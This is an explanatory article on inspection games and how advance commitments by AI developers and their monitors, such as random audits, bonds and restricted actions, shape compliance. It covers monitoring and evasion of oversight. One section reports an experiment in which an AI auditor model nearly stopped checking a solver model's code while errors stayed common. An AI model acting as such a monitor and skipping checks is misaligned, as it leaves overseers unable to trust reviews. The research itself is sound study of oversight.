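# Commitments made in advance by AI developers and those who monitor them

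## The monitoring game and what it means to commit in advance

A monitoring game is a mathematical model in which one party would sometimes profit from breaking a rule, and a second party can check for violations, but checking costs money. Economists call this an inspection game and have applied it to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

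The supervision of artificial intelligence has the same structure. The developer is the company that builds and deploys an AI system. The rule might require it to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, which takes time and may delay a product. The monitor is the regulator, auditor or outside evaluator who inspects the developer. A developer may cut corners when nobody checks, and a monitor may stop checking once the developer seems to comply.

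Either side can try to change this by committing in advance, which means giving up some of its freedom before the game begins. To see what a commitment adds, we first need to know how the game goes without one.

### The players and their payoffs

The developer chooses to comply with the rule or violate it, and the monitor chooses whether to inspect. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell of the table is the developer's payoff, and the second is the monitor's.

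| | Monitor does not inspect | Monitor inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Developer violates** | 4, −10 | −6, −4 |

The zeros are the baseline, where the developer follows the rule and the monitor does not inspect. If the monitor inspects a compliant developer, both lose 1. The monitor has paid for an inspection that found nothing, and the developer has lost staff time and exposed technical secrets valuable to competitors. Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to dislike inspections.

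If the monitor doesn't inspect, a violation gives the developer 4, the value of the time and money it saved. The monitor gets −10, because the harm it exists to prevent goes ahead. If the monitor does inspect, it catches the violation, and the developer gets −6, which covers the penalty and the damage to its reputation. The monitor gets −4 because it has paid for the inspection and some harm remains, but this is still 6 better than if it had not inspected.

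The numbers are illustrative and are not dollar amounts. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) explain in *Game Theory* that a payoff measures how much a player likes an outcome, including the player's attitude to risk, and that the units are arbitrary. Doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding a constant to them, does not change that player's preferences. The sizes of the developer's loss of 1 and the monitor's loss of 1 therefore cannot be compared.

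This game simplifies inspections in two ways that matter later. An inspection always finds a violation if there is one, and it never raises a false alarm. Real inspections can miss violations and raise false alarms. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) observes that both players have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

### Two temptations

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium.

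If the developer complies and the monitor does not inspect, the developer violates because doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 4. The monitor then prefers to inspect, since −4 is better than −10. If the monitor inspects, the developer prefers to comply, since −1 is better than −6. Once the developer complies, the monitor gains 1 by not inspecting, which brings both back to where they started. Von Stengel says this cycle of preferences is why inspection games have no solution in fixed choices.

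Two of the four steps are the temptations that any commitment has to overcome. The developer gains by violating when it thinks an inspection is unlikely, and the monitor saves money by not inspecting a developer it expects to comply. The monitor's temptation is easy to overlook because skipping those inspections looks like sensible economy, but doing so gives the developer a reason to violate again.

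Playing cautiously doesn't lead to a stable outcome either. Suppose each player picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. The developer complies, which guarantees it at least −1, and the monitor inspects, which guarantees it at least −4. Both get −1, but once the monitor sees that the developer always complies, it would do better to stop inspecting.

### The equilibrium without commitment

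The players' remaining option is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as rolling a die to decide whether to inspect. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. This game has exactly one, which can be found with a few lines of algebra.

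Let p be the probability that the monitor inspects. A developer that complies loses 1 whenever an inspection comes, so on average it gets −p. A developer that violates gets 4 with probability 1 − p and −6 with probability p:

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

If p is 0.2, violating brings 2 and complying −0.2, so the developer violates. If p is 0.6, violating brings −2 and complying −0.6, so it complies. Only when the two averages are equal is the developer willing to mix:

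−p = 4 − 10p, which gives p = 4/9

Now let q be the probability that the developer violates. A monitor that does not inspect gets −10q on average. A monitor that inspects gets −1 from a compliant developer and −4 from a violating one:

−1(1 − q) − 4q = −1 − 3q

The monitor is willing to mix only when these are equal:

−10q = −1 − 3q, which gives q = 1/7

So the monitor inspects with probability 4/9, about 44 per cent of the time, and the developer violates with probability 1/7, about 14 per cent. The average payoffs are then −4/9 for the developer and −10/7, or about −1.43, for the monitor. Both would be better off in the top left cell, where each gets 0, but neither can get there by its own choice alone. If the developer expects no inspection, it gains by violating.

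Turocy and von Stengel explain that a player can randomise between two options only because they are worth the same to it, and that if it settled on one, the other side would respond and make that option a bad one. They also offer a reading in which no individual has to randomise. Across a large number of developers and inspections, 1/7 of the developers violate and monitors visit 4/9 of all the developers. If monitors inspected more than that, violating would no longer be worthwhile and would become rarer, and inspecting would then stop being worth its cost.

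On this reading, out of 63 encounters 9 involve a violation, and the monitor misses 5 of the 9.

The least intuitive feature of the equilibrium is that each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. Suppose a legislature raises the penalty, so that a caught violator gets −16 instead of −6. The violation rate stays at 1/7, because the monitor's payoffs have not changed and that rate still leaves it indifferent. The inspection rate falls from 4/9 to 4/19, because a smaller chance of a larger penalty deters equally well. The harsher law therefore leaves the monitor no better off, while the developer gains because it faces fewer inspections.

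Turocy and von Stengel show the same effect in a game between a software vendor and a customer who may break the licence terms. A customer who cheats gets 10 if successful and −90 if caught, so the vendor needs to inspect only one time in ten. Customers still cheat one time in five. The economist Kirstein similarly finds that doping controls in sport cannot achieve complete deterrence in equilibrium, and that heavier punishment does not make athletes more likely to comply.

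Cheaper inspections do reduce violations. The violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the harm it averts, here 1/7. Halving the cost of an equally effective inspection would halve the rate to 1/14.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, start from evidence that individuals often comply even though inspections are rare. In their laboratory experiment, participants moved between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, depending on whether earlier checks had found them compliant. Compliance responded to the incentives less sharply than the theory predicts. The developer in the algebra switches abruptly at 4/9, but real developers would probably shift more gradually around such a threshold, with some complying well below it. The algebra is therefore a safer guide to the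 direction of the incentives than to the exact fractions.

### How fewer options can help a player

An announcement alone doesn't solve the problem for either player, because each would gain by breaking its word once the other believed it. A developer that promises to always comply stands to gain 4 by breaking that promise if the monitor believes it and stops inspecting. Similarly, if a monitor promises frequent inspections and the developer believes it and complies, every visit is a waste of money. A commitment is credible only if it gives the other side reason to expect that the player will keep it even when it would gain by breaking it.

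The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how this can be done. His central claim is the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 retrospective, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it repeatedly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

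Schelling's best-known illustration, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), is of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I will not go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away rather than pay it. He gets the house for $16,000 because he has made every higher price worse for himself and the seller can see that he would refuse it.

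The same thing can happen in the monitoring game. Suppose the developer loses the ability to violate, perhaps because its systems will not release a model until the required tests have run. Violating was the only option that ever gave it a positive payoff. But the monitor knows the developer cannot violate, so it has no reason to inspect. Both players get 0, and the developer is 4/9 better off than when it could violate.

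The commitment works only if the monitor knows about it. If the developer commits in secret, the monitor still inspects with probability 4/9, and the developer's payoff stays at −4/9. And if the monitor can find out about the commitment only through a full inspection, the commitment hasn't avoided the inspection it was meant to avoid.

Binding the monitor is difficult for a different reason. The threats that most interested Schelling don't have to be carried out if they succeed, since a country that deters an attack never has to retaliate. But a monitor that pledges to inspect must keep paying for visits even after the pledge has made developers honest. Such a pledge can still be worthwhile. A monitor that commits first and lets the developer see the commitment has what economists call leadership, and von Stengel shows that this raises the inspector's payoff.

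### Kinds of commitment device

A commitment device is anything that, before play begins, removes some of a player's options or reduces the payoff from choosing them. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call a device "hard" if it removes options and "soft" if it reduces their payoff.

The time lock on a bank vault is a hard device because a clerk who cannot open the vault cannot give in to a robber. Schelling mentions it alongside numbered traffic tickets, which a police officer cannot erase once he has begun writing, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him. The $5,000 bet is soft because the buyer can still pay more, though he will then lose the $5,000.

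The effect of a soft device depends on what triggers the penalty. Suppose the developer puts up a bond, a sum that it forfeits if someone finds a violation. If only the monitor's inspections can find one, the bond works like the higher fine above: it reduces inspections and leaves the violation rate at 1/7. If violations can also come to light through employees or through the damage they do, the bond also reduces the 4 that the developer gets from an uninspected violation. If discovery were certain, a bond worth more than 4 to the developer would make it lose by violating, whether or not the monitor inspected. Similarly, a monitor that loses more than 1 each time it skips a promised inspection will inspect as promised.

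Devices also differ in who has to agree to them. A player can make a one-sided commitment alone, for example by spending money it cannot recover or by publicly staking its reputation. A two-sided commitment, such as a contract, takes effect only when both players consent.

Commitments can also be unconditional or conditional. "We will inspect half of all releases" is unconditional. A conditional commitment depends on what the other player has committed to. For example, the monitor might bind itself to fewer visits provided that the developer binds itself to keep complete records. Dafoe and colleagues use the term more widely, for commitments that depend on the other side's actions or on outside events, and they use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why such commitments are attractive. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual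 cooperation to mutual defection. If one player simply promises to cooperate, the other still does better by defecting. But if one player makes a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and it will choose cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that conditional commitments are harder to build, probably because the player must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Such commitments can also blur the line between one-sided and two-sided commitment. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating American state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Each state acts for itself, but the effect is that of a joint agreement. Whether a developer and a monitor can do something similar depends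 on what each can observe of the other's promise.

### Four questions to ask of any commitment

Schelling's bet works only if several conditions hold at once, and the same conditions determine whether a commitment by a developer or a monitor will work. They concern whom the commitment binds and to what, who can see it, what the bound party loses by breaking it, and who can release that party from it.

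A vague answer to the first question weakens a commitment. Schelling argues that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgement, because both sides may later prefer to agree that the limit has not quite been reached. The threat should also depend on visible acts, even if the real concern is something else. For example, a rule against carrying weapons is easier to enforce than a rule against intending to use them.

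For a commitment to be seen, the other side must know that it exists, and someone must be able to tell afterwards whether the player kept it. A commitment is verifiable if an outsider can check both. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, declared that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the amounts that each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have established later whether a country had gained or lost. Schelling reports that the agency's plan "suffered from implausibility".

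A commitment is convincing only if the player could bear the penalty for breaking it. A contractor without assets cannot make a convincing promise to pay damages. A bigger penalty does not always help, because people may doubt that anyone will impose it. In Schelling's example, a donor threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses any of it, but this would hurt both of them so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe. A player can also stake its reputation, but this works only where the public learns both what the player promised and what it did.

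The most easily forgotten question is whether someone can release a player from a commitment. In the house sale, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off would be too expensive. He also distinguishes these commitments from a promise made to the other player, who can always release the promiser.

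Suppose a contract between only the developer and the monitor requires the monitor to inspect. If the developer has complied by the time the inspection is due, inspecting will lower each party's payoff by 1, so both would gain by cancelling it. Economists call such a change of terms by the parties themselves renegotiation. A developer that expects it has little reason to comply. The power to release the monitor from the contract therefore has to belong to someone who does not gain from the cancellation. Schelling imagined institutions that would hold other people's commitments as a business and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

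## When only the monitor commits: arms-control inspectors

When governments discussed a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1960s, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious events, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. No government wanted unlimited visits, so the inspectors would have had to divide a small number of visits among many suspicious events.

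The mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled this problem as a game. In 1966 another mathematician, Michael Maschler, changed the game so that the inspector could commit to a policy in advance. The inspector's odds of visiting stayed essentially the same, but the inspected country now complied for as long as the inspector had visits left.

### Dresher's game and Maschler's change

Dresher's game is zero-sum, with a fixed number of time periods and a smaller number of inspections. The inspected country violates the treaty at most once, and it can count the inspections as they happen. An inspection during a violation always detects it and ends the game.

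The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation and −1 for missing one. If it visits in the first period, the country sees this and can safely violate in the second. If it saves the visit, a violation in the first period succeeds. In equilibrium, the inspector visits and the country violates in the first period with probability 1/3 each, and the inspector loses 1/3 on average. With three periods and one inspection, the inspector's chances of visiting in each period are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so it is most likely to visit in the last.

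Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain, since a caught violation means the treaty has failed, which is bad for both. He also let the inspector announce a random policy and commit to it. In each period, a device with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, determines whether the inspector visits. The country knows the odds but has to act before it learns the result.

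Von Stengel extended this model to repeated violations of varying value. Suppose there are two periods, and that when a violation is caught, the inspector now loses 1/2 and the country loses 1. By his formulas, commitment reduces the inspector's average loss from 2/3 to 1/3, and the probability that the country violates at some point from 7/9 to 1/3.

The remaining violations all happen in the second period, after the monitor has used its only visit on the wheel's instruction. A monitor with a fixed number of inspections per year has the same weakness if the developer can count them. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. In the running game, the monitor makes a new draw for every release, so it never runs out of inspections.

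### Why the same inspection rate now produces compliance

Von Stengel proves a general result for games with two options on each side. Let g be what the developer gains by violating when no inspection comes, and let k be what it loses by violating when one does. The developer is indifferent when the monitor inspects with probability

p\* = g / (g + k)

In the running game, g is 4 and k is 5 (the difference between −1 and −6), so p\* is 4/9. This is also the inspection rate in the equilibrium without commitment. The result is that if the players' preferences run in the cycle that the payoff table produces, and the monitor prefers compliance when it inspects at p\*, then the monitor's best commitment is to inspect at exactly p\*, and the developer complies.

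The table shows what happens if the monitor binds itself to other rates.

| Committed inspection rate | Developer's response | Monitor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violates | −10 |
| 0.4 | Violates | −7.6 |
| 4/9 | Complies | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | Complies | −0.5 |
| 1 | Complies | −1 |

When the monitor commits to inspecting with probability 4/9, its payoff is −4/9, compared with −10/7 without commitment. It inspects just as often in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the developer's behaviour. At this inspection rate, the monitor averages −4/9 against a compliant developer and −22/3 against a violating one. The developer always complies when the monitor commits, but otherwise violates one time in seven, which lowers the monitor's average to −10/7. The developer's payoff is −4/9 in both cases, so only the monitor gains.

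At a rate of 4/9, the developer does equally well by complying or violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent country would do what the inspector preferred, so the developer complies. He also noted that the inspector barely needs this assumption, because it can raise its rate slightly. At a rate of 0.45, complying gives the developer −0.45 and violating gives it −0.5, so it strictly prefers to comply, and the monitor's payoff is still −0.45.

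Later authors turned this into a proof. Suppose the developer sometimes violated when the inspection rate was exactly 4/9. The monitor would then want a rate just above 4/9, but for any such rate, a slightly lower one above 4/9 would also work with less inspection. The monitor would have no best choice, so the only equilibrium is the one in which the developer complies at 4/9. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) explain in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that a leader can steer an indifferent follower this way in any game without ties of a special kind. They also show that in such games, a leader's best commitment is already part of a Nash equilibrium if it involves no randomising. The monitoring game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so the best commitment has to be random. Always inspecting would also secure compliance, but it would reduce the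 monitor's payoff by 1 per release instead of 4/9.

A real monitor should probably inspect more than 4/9 of the time, because it will not know the developer's payoffs exactly and inspecting too little is much worse than inspecting too much. If it inspects half the time, it loses an extra 0.06 per release. If it inspects 40 per cent of the time, the developer violates and the monitor loses more than 7.

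Maschler's model covers two of the four questions from the previous section. The commitment binds the inspector to stated odds of a visit, and the inspected country knows those odds. The model does not cover what the inspector would lose by breaking the commitment, or who could excuse the inspector from a visit. Both matter because, under the commitment, every visit finds a compliant developer, and both sides would gain by cancelling it.

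### Harsher penalties with and without commitment

The previous section's result, that a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged, holds only when the monitor has not committed. Suppose the developer's payoff when caught falls from −6 to −12. Violating now gives it 4 − 16p on average, and it is indifferent between violating and complying when p is 4/15, or about 27 per cent.

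| Developer's payoff if caught | Monitor committed? | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Monitor's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | No | 4/9 | 1/7 | −10/7 | −4/9 |
| −6 | Yes | 4/9 | 0 | −4/9 | −4/9 |
| −12 | No | 4/15 | 1/7 | −10/7 | −4/15 |
| −12 | Yes | 4/15 | 0 | −4/15 | −4/15 |

When the monitor commits, the harsher penalty benefits the monitor as well as the developer. The monitor can then secure full compliance for 4/15 per release instead of 4/9.

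However, penalties can also harm the organization that sets them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies an auditor that chooses both its inspection probabilities and the size of the penalty. The main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. Heavy fines deter snooping, but they also create a fearful workplace and lower productivity, which harms the hospital whether or not it catches anyone. The hospital commits first, and the employee then picks the most attractive target.

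The running game can include the same trade-off. If a caught developer gets −F, the committed monitor has to inspect with probability 4/(3 + F), so each further increase in the penalty reduces inspections by less. If each point of penalty also lowered the monitor's payoff by 0.02, the best penalty would be about 11. Without commitment, the monitor's payoff would be −10/7 at any penalty in this range, so it would have no reason to accept that reduction for a harsher penalty.

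The problem that Blocki and colleagues solved is harder because the auditor has many possible targets. For a fixed penalty, standard methods can find the best inspection probabilities. When the penalty can vary too, those methods no longer work, and a simple search can miss the best answer. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the best answer as the user wants.

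Commitment also makes late inspections useful. Suppose an inspection finds a violation only after most of the harm has happened, so the monitor gets −9 from a caught violation instead of −4. Without commitment, the monitor has little reason to inspect, and the violation rate rises from 1/7 to 1/2. With commitment, nothing changes, because the developer never violates and the monitor never receives the −9. Von Stengel makes the same point about Maschler's game, where the result holds however bad a caught violation is for the inspector. This matters for AI systems already in use, since an audit may reveal a problem only after people have been harmed.

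### What experiments add

Cason and Gangadharan fixed the inspection probabilities in their laboratory experiment, so participants in effect faced a committed monitor. Participants responded only weakly to the incentives, which supports the direction of Maschler's result and is another reason to inspect somewhat more often than the formula requires. The experiment does not test the other half of the theory, that a monitor without a commitment will inspect less often, because no participant could choose to inspect less.

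An experiment with two AI models comes closer to testing this. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the solver, to write computer programs and another, the auditor, to check them. Their theoretical model has the same structure as the monitoring game. In both, a harsher penalty reduces inspections in equilibrium but does not reduce misbehaviour.

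In the experiment, the solver received a programming problem and either submitted code or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them in turn for 80 rounds and tested them on 200 problems not used in training, with eight attempts at each.

Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor had almost stopped checking by midway through training, when it let the code pass 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to rewards that gave the auditor too little reason to keep inspecting as correct solutions became more common. This resembles the monitor's temptation in the running game, but the auditor still had plenty of wrong code to find. At the end of training, the solver submitted wrong code in about 60 per cent of all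 attempts on the held-out problems.

To fix this, the researchers kept changing the rewards. After each round, a separate program chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well. The share of attempts in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. It ended between 59.8 and 62.2 per cent with either of two fixed sets of rewards or with the solver trained alone. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining problems it would probably have got wrong. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, it again submitted less wrong code but solved fewer problems than the solver trained with a simple fixed reward.

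The experiment used only one training run per method, and its main comparison did not hold the auditor to a fixed inspection rate or change the penalty while keeping everything else the same. The comparison therefore shows that an auditor can stop checking while errors remain common, but not that a commitment would have prevented this.

Agarwal and colleagues propose something close to Maschler's roulette wheel. The auditor would send every answer it found suspicious to a more reliable judge, and a random draw would send a fixed share of the rest. The draw would take place after both models had acted, and neither would see the result. Every answer would then face some minimum chance of review, even if the auditor never objected. They add that this would deter errors only if the penalty were also large relative to what the solver gains. In the running game, the developer would still violate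 every time if the guaranteed review rate were 10 per cent.

### If the developer cannot quite see the commitment

So far the developer has known the monitor's policy exactly. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell found that if the follower has a chance, however small, of misreading the leader's choice, the leader's advantage disappears in any equilibrium where neither player randomises between its options.

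Suppose the monitor can either inspect half of all releases or never inspect. The developer receives a report of which policy the monitor has chosen, and the report is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the developer is certain that the monitor has chosen to inspect half of all releases, it will treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and comply anyway. But then the monitor can save money by never inspecting. The developer can foresee this, so it has no reason to be certain.

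Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the error is small. In the example, the monitor adopts the policy of no inspections about once in 800 times, which is often enough for the developer to take a report of no inspections seriously. After such a report, the developer violates about 5 per cent of the time, which is enough to stop the monitor from skipping inspections more often. The monitor's average payoff is −0.503, compared with −0.5 if the developer could see the policy perfectly. This is the example's only equilibrium, so a small error lowers the monitor's payoff very little.

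The reply is reassuring only when the error is small. A developer may be able to read the monitor's policy in a treaty or contract, but it cannot determine the actual inspection probability from the visits it sees. Over nine releases, a monitor that inspects with probability 4/9 makes four visits on average, while one that has quietly cut the probability to 1/3 makes three. A developer that counts three visits cannot reliably tell which monitor it faces, even though violating would be worthwhile at the lower probability. The monitor therefore needs a way to prove that it used the promised probability, which a later section covers.

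### Public odds and secret draws

The developer should know the odds of an inspection but not which releases will be inspected. Suppose the monitor still inspects 4/9 of releases but publishes the list in advance. The developer complies on the listed releases and violates on all the others. Its average payoff rises from −4/9 to 16/9, and the monitor's falls from −4/9 to −6, which is far worse for the monitor than making no commitment.

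Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this difference in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In their test, a company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checks four rounds chosen at random. The company wants the figure to look 5 percentage points better than it is. When it knows which rounds the auditor will check, it reports honestly in those and exaggerates in the rest, so the auditor never catches it.

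When the company knows only how the auditor chooses the rounds, it can no longer use the same trick. Burnat and Davidson tried two substitutes. In one, the company exaggerates in every round. In the other, it guesses which rounds the auditor will check and reports honestly in those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, on average at rounds 1.3 and 2.1 respectively, counting the first round as round 0. Guessing is a poor strategy because there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

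The simulation contains no payoffs, so it does not establish what a rational company would do instead, but it does show that a random schedule loses its value once the company learns the draw. Blocki and colleagues defend making the policy itself public, comparing auditing to cryptography, where a good method should remain secure even when everyone knows how it works. In Maschler's game, the policy works because it is public.

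A committed inspection rate is of little use if the inspections are weak. In another test by Burnat and Davidson, the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 to about 10 percentage points, so the auditor missed an exaggeration of 5 points under all three fixed schedules in the test. When the auditor also rejected any report based on fewer than 500 cases, it caught the company at the first check. A monitor's commitment should therefore state what evidence the developer must supply as well as how often the monitor will inspect.

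### When waiting is better than committing

Maschler's inspector cannot see a violation unless it visits. When a violation is visible without an inspection, a monitor may do better by staying free to react. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, give the example of an oil spill. An environmental agency could commit to investigating every spill with the same intensity, or it could wait to see how large the spill is and investigate large ones harder.

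In the model, the offender chooses how serious a violation to commit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the enforcer chooses the probability of identifying the offender. Identifying the offender undoes some of the harm. One worked example gives these results.

| Order of play | Seriousness of violation | Probability of detection | Enforcer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 0.73 | 0.40 | −0.56 |
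| Enforcer commits first | 0.44 | 0.58 | −0.5 |
| Enforcer waits and reacts | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.4 |

Committing in advance deters slightly more than waiting, but the enforcer must then investigate just as intensively however small the offence turns out to be. If the enforcer waits to see the offence before deciding how hard to investigate, the offender still holds back because a larger offence would bring a harder investigation, and the enforcer spends much less.

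Leshem and Tabbach show that commitment is better than waiting if the cost of enforcement rises linearly with the probability of detection. In that case, an enforcer that has not committed ignores every offence below a certain size and pursues every larger one as hard as it can, so the offender stays just below that size.

Both outcomes are possible in the running game if the monitor can see violations before it decides whether to inspect. If the developer can only comply or violate, it complies because it knows that a violation will bring an inspection and a payoff of −6. The monitor then has no need to inspect, and both get 0, which is better for both than the −4/9 under commitment. But if the developer can also choose smaller violations, with the gains and harms shrinking in proportion, an inspection is worthwhile only if the violation is at least 1/7 of the full size. The developer stays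 just below that, and the monitor gets about −10/7, the same as if it had neither committed nor seen anything.

Leshem and Tabbach compare waiting with only one kind of commitment, a fixed level of enforcement. An enforcer that could promise to investigate fully after any violation, and never otherwise, would get full compliance without having to investigate at all. They set this promise aside because it would be difficult to establish and hard to believe, since the enforcer would rather let a small violation pass.

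The choice therefore depends on how easily the monitor can see that a rule has been broken. A developer that skips a safety test before release may leave no sign of it, so a monitor that waits for evidence will often act too late, and random inspections fixed in advance work better. A late safety report is easy to see, so the monitor can respond according to how late it is, as long as it does not ignore small delays so predictably that developers plan on them.

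## When both players commit: restricted actions and conditional promises

A monitor that commits to random inspections gets full compliance, but it has to keep inspecting developers that have done nothing wrong. In the running game it inspects 4/9 of all releases, and each player's payoff is −4/9. Both players can do better if the developer commits as well.

If the developer could visibly give up the option to violate, the monitor would not need to inspect and both would get a payoff of 0, as the first section explained. Usually, though, the monitor has to inspect the developer to confirm that it has given up that option.

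### A bond and a fixed inspection rate

When the monitor has to check the developer's restraint, each side can give something up. The developer posts a bond B, which it forfeits if an inspection finds a violation, and the monitor commits to inspecting with probability p. A compliant developer still gets −p on average. A violating developer gets 4 if no inspection comes and −6 − B if one does:

4(1 − p) − (6 + B)p = 4 − 10p − Bp

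The developer complies if this is no more than −p:

−p ≥ 4 − 10p − Bp, which gives B ≥ 4/p − 9

| Inspection rate p | Smallest bond that secures compliance | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 0.2 | 11 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 31 | −0.1 |
| 0.05 | 71 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 391 | −0.01 |

The developer complies without a bond when the monitor's rate is 4/9, which is the leadership result. With a bond of 31, the monitor can cut its rate to 10 per cent, and each player gets −0.1 instead of −4/9.

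Each time the inspection rate is halved, the players save less and the bond rises by more. Going from 20 to 10 per cent saves each player 0.1 per release and adds 20 to the bond, while going from 2 to 1 per cent saves 0.01 and adds 200. A bond of 31 is already nearly eight times what the developer gains from an uninspected violation, and a small company may not have the money.

Large bonds also make mistakes expensive. Suppose one in ten inspections of a compliant developer wrongly leads to the loss of its bond. At an inspection rate of 10 per cent, the bond has to be about 34.4, because the developer might lose it whether or not it complies. The false alarms reduce the developer's average payoff to −0.44, which cancels its entire gain from posting the bond.

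The two commitments are also very unequal when one stands without the other.

| Developer's bond | Monitor's commitment | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Monitor's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4/9 | 1/7 | −10/7 | −4/9 |
| None | Inspects 10% | 0.1 | 1 | −9.4 | 3 |
| 31 | None | 0.1 | 1/7 | −10/7 | −0.1 |
| 31 | Inspects 10% | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The developer gains from posting the bond whether or not the monitor commits, because the monitor inspects less often when the developer has more to lose. The monitor gains from the bond only if it then commits too. If the monitor commits to a 10 per cent inspection rate and no bond follows, the developer violates every time. The developer can therefore safely go first, but the monitor should either wait for the bond or make its own promise depend on it.

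These figures assume that the forfeited bond goes to someone other than the monitor. A monitor that kept the money would have more reason to inspect, but it would also profit from false accusations.

### Ruling out actions before play

A bond leaves the developer free to violate at a price, but players can also rule out some of their actions altogether. Suppose that before the running game begins, both players simultaneously choose whether to discard one of their two options, publicly and irrevocably. If neither randomises at this stage, there are two equilibria. In one, the developer discards violation, the monitor keeps both options and does not inspect, and both get 0. In the other, the monitor discards the option not to inspect, the developer keeps both options and complies, and both get −1.

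The second equilibrium is worse for both, but neither can escape it alone. A developer that gave up violating would still face an inspection every time. A monitor that kept both options would return to the game without commitment, where it gets −10/7. A law that requires an inspection of every release could lead to this equilibrium, because it removes the developer's reason to make its restraint visible.

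*Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies such games in general. Each player can bind itself, but the two cannot make an enforceable joint agreement. Both players first choose, at the same time, which range of actions to keep. Each then sees both ranges and picks an action from its own. The actions are numbers, such as tax rates. For any choice by the other side, each player has a single best number and does worse the further it moves from it. These assumptions exclude games like the running game, where players randomise between separate options, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

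Bade and colleagues call an outcome implementable if it can result from an equilibrium of the two-stage game. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game is implementable, because each player can give up every action except its equilibrium action. The outcome of leadership by either player is also implementable, because the leader can keep one action while the follower keeps them all.

Other outcomes are possible, but in each of them at least one player makes the same choice it would have made if it had ruled nothing out. Suppose instead that both players would rather choose something outside their ranges, so each chooses the edge of its range. One of them could then have done better by setting its edge slightly closer to the action it prefers, because the other would have stayed at its own edge. The original pair of ranges was therefore not an equilibrium.

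Bade and colleagues use this to show that a simple pair of commitments can produce any implementable outcome. One player commits to a single action, and the other rules out either all actions above or all actions below its best reply to that action. For each outcome, there are only four such pairs to check. Letting the players narrow their ranges over several rounds adds no new outcomes.

The same fact explains why these outcomes are generally inefficient, meaning that some other pair of actions would be better for at least one player and worse for neither. A player at its best reply loses almost nothing by changing its action slightly, but the right change usually helps the other player enough that it could make a small concession in return and still be better off. Self-imposed restrictions cannot secure this exchange, because each player would want to go back on its part. The proof covers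 games with smooth payoffs and outcomes that are not at the limits of what the players can do. The problem does not arise in the running game because full compliance is such a limit.

Bade and colleagues apply the theory to two countries that compete for mobile capital by cutting taxes. A treaty sets a range of permitted tax rates for each country, and each then picks a rate within its range. Every implementable treaty that differs from the original equilibrium makes both countries better off, but none is efficient. For each such treaty, there is an outcome in which one country sets its rate first that is at least as good for both.

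Restricting both players' actions can achieve more than leadership, but only in certain games. Suppose a higher action by one player always helps the other, or always hurts it, and neither leadership outcome improves on the Nash equilibria. Then both players can gain from the restrictions only if at least one player's best reply sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the other's action increases.

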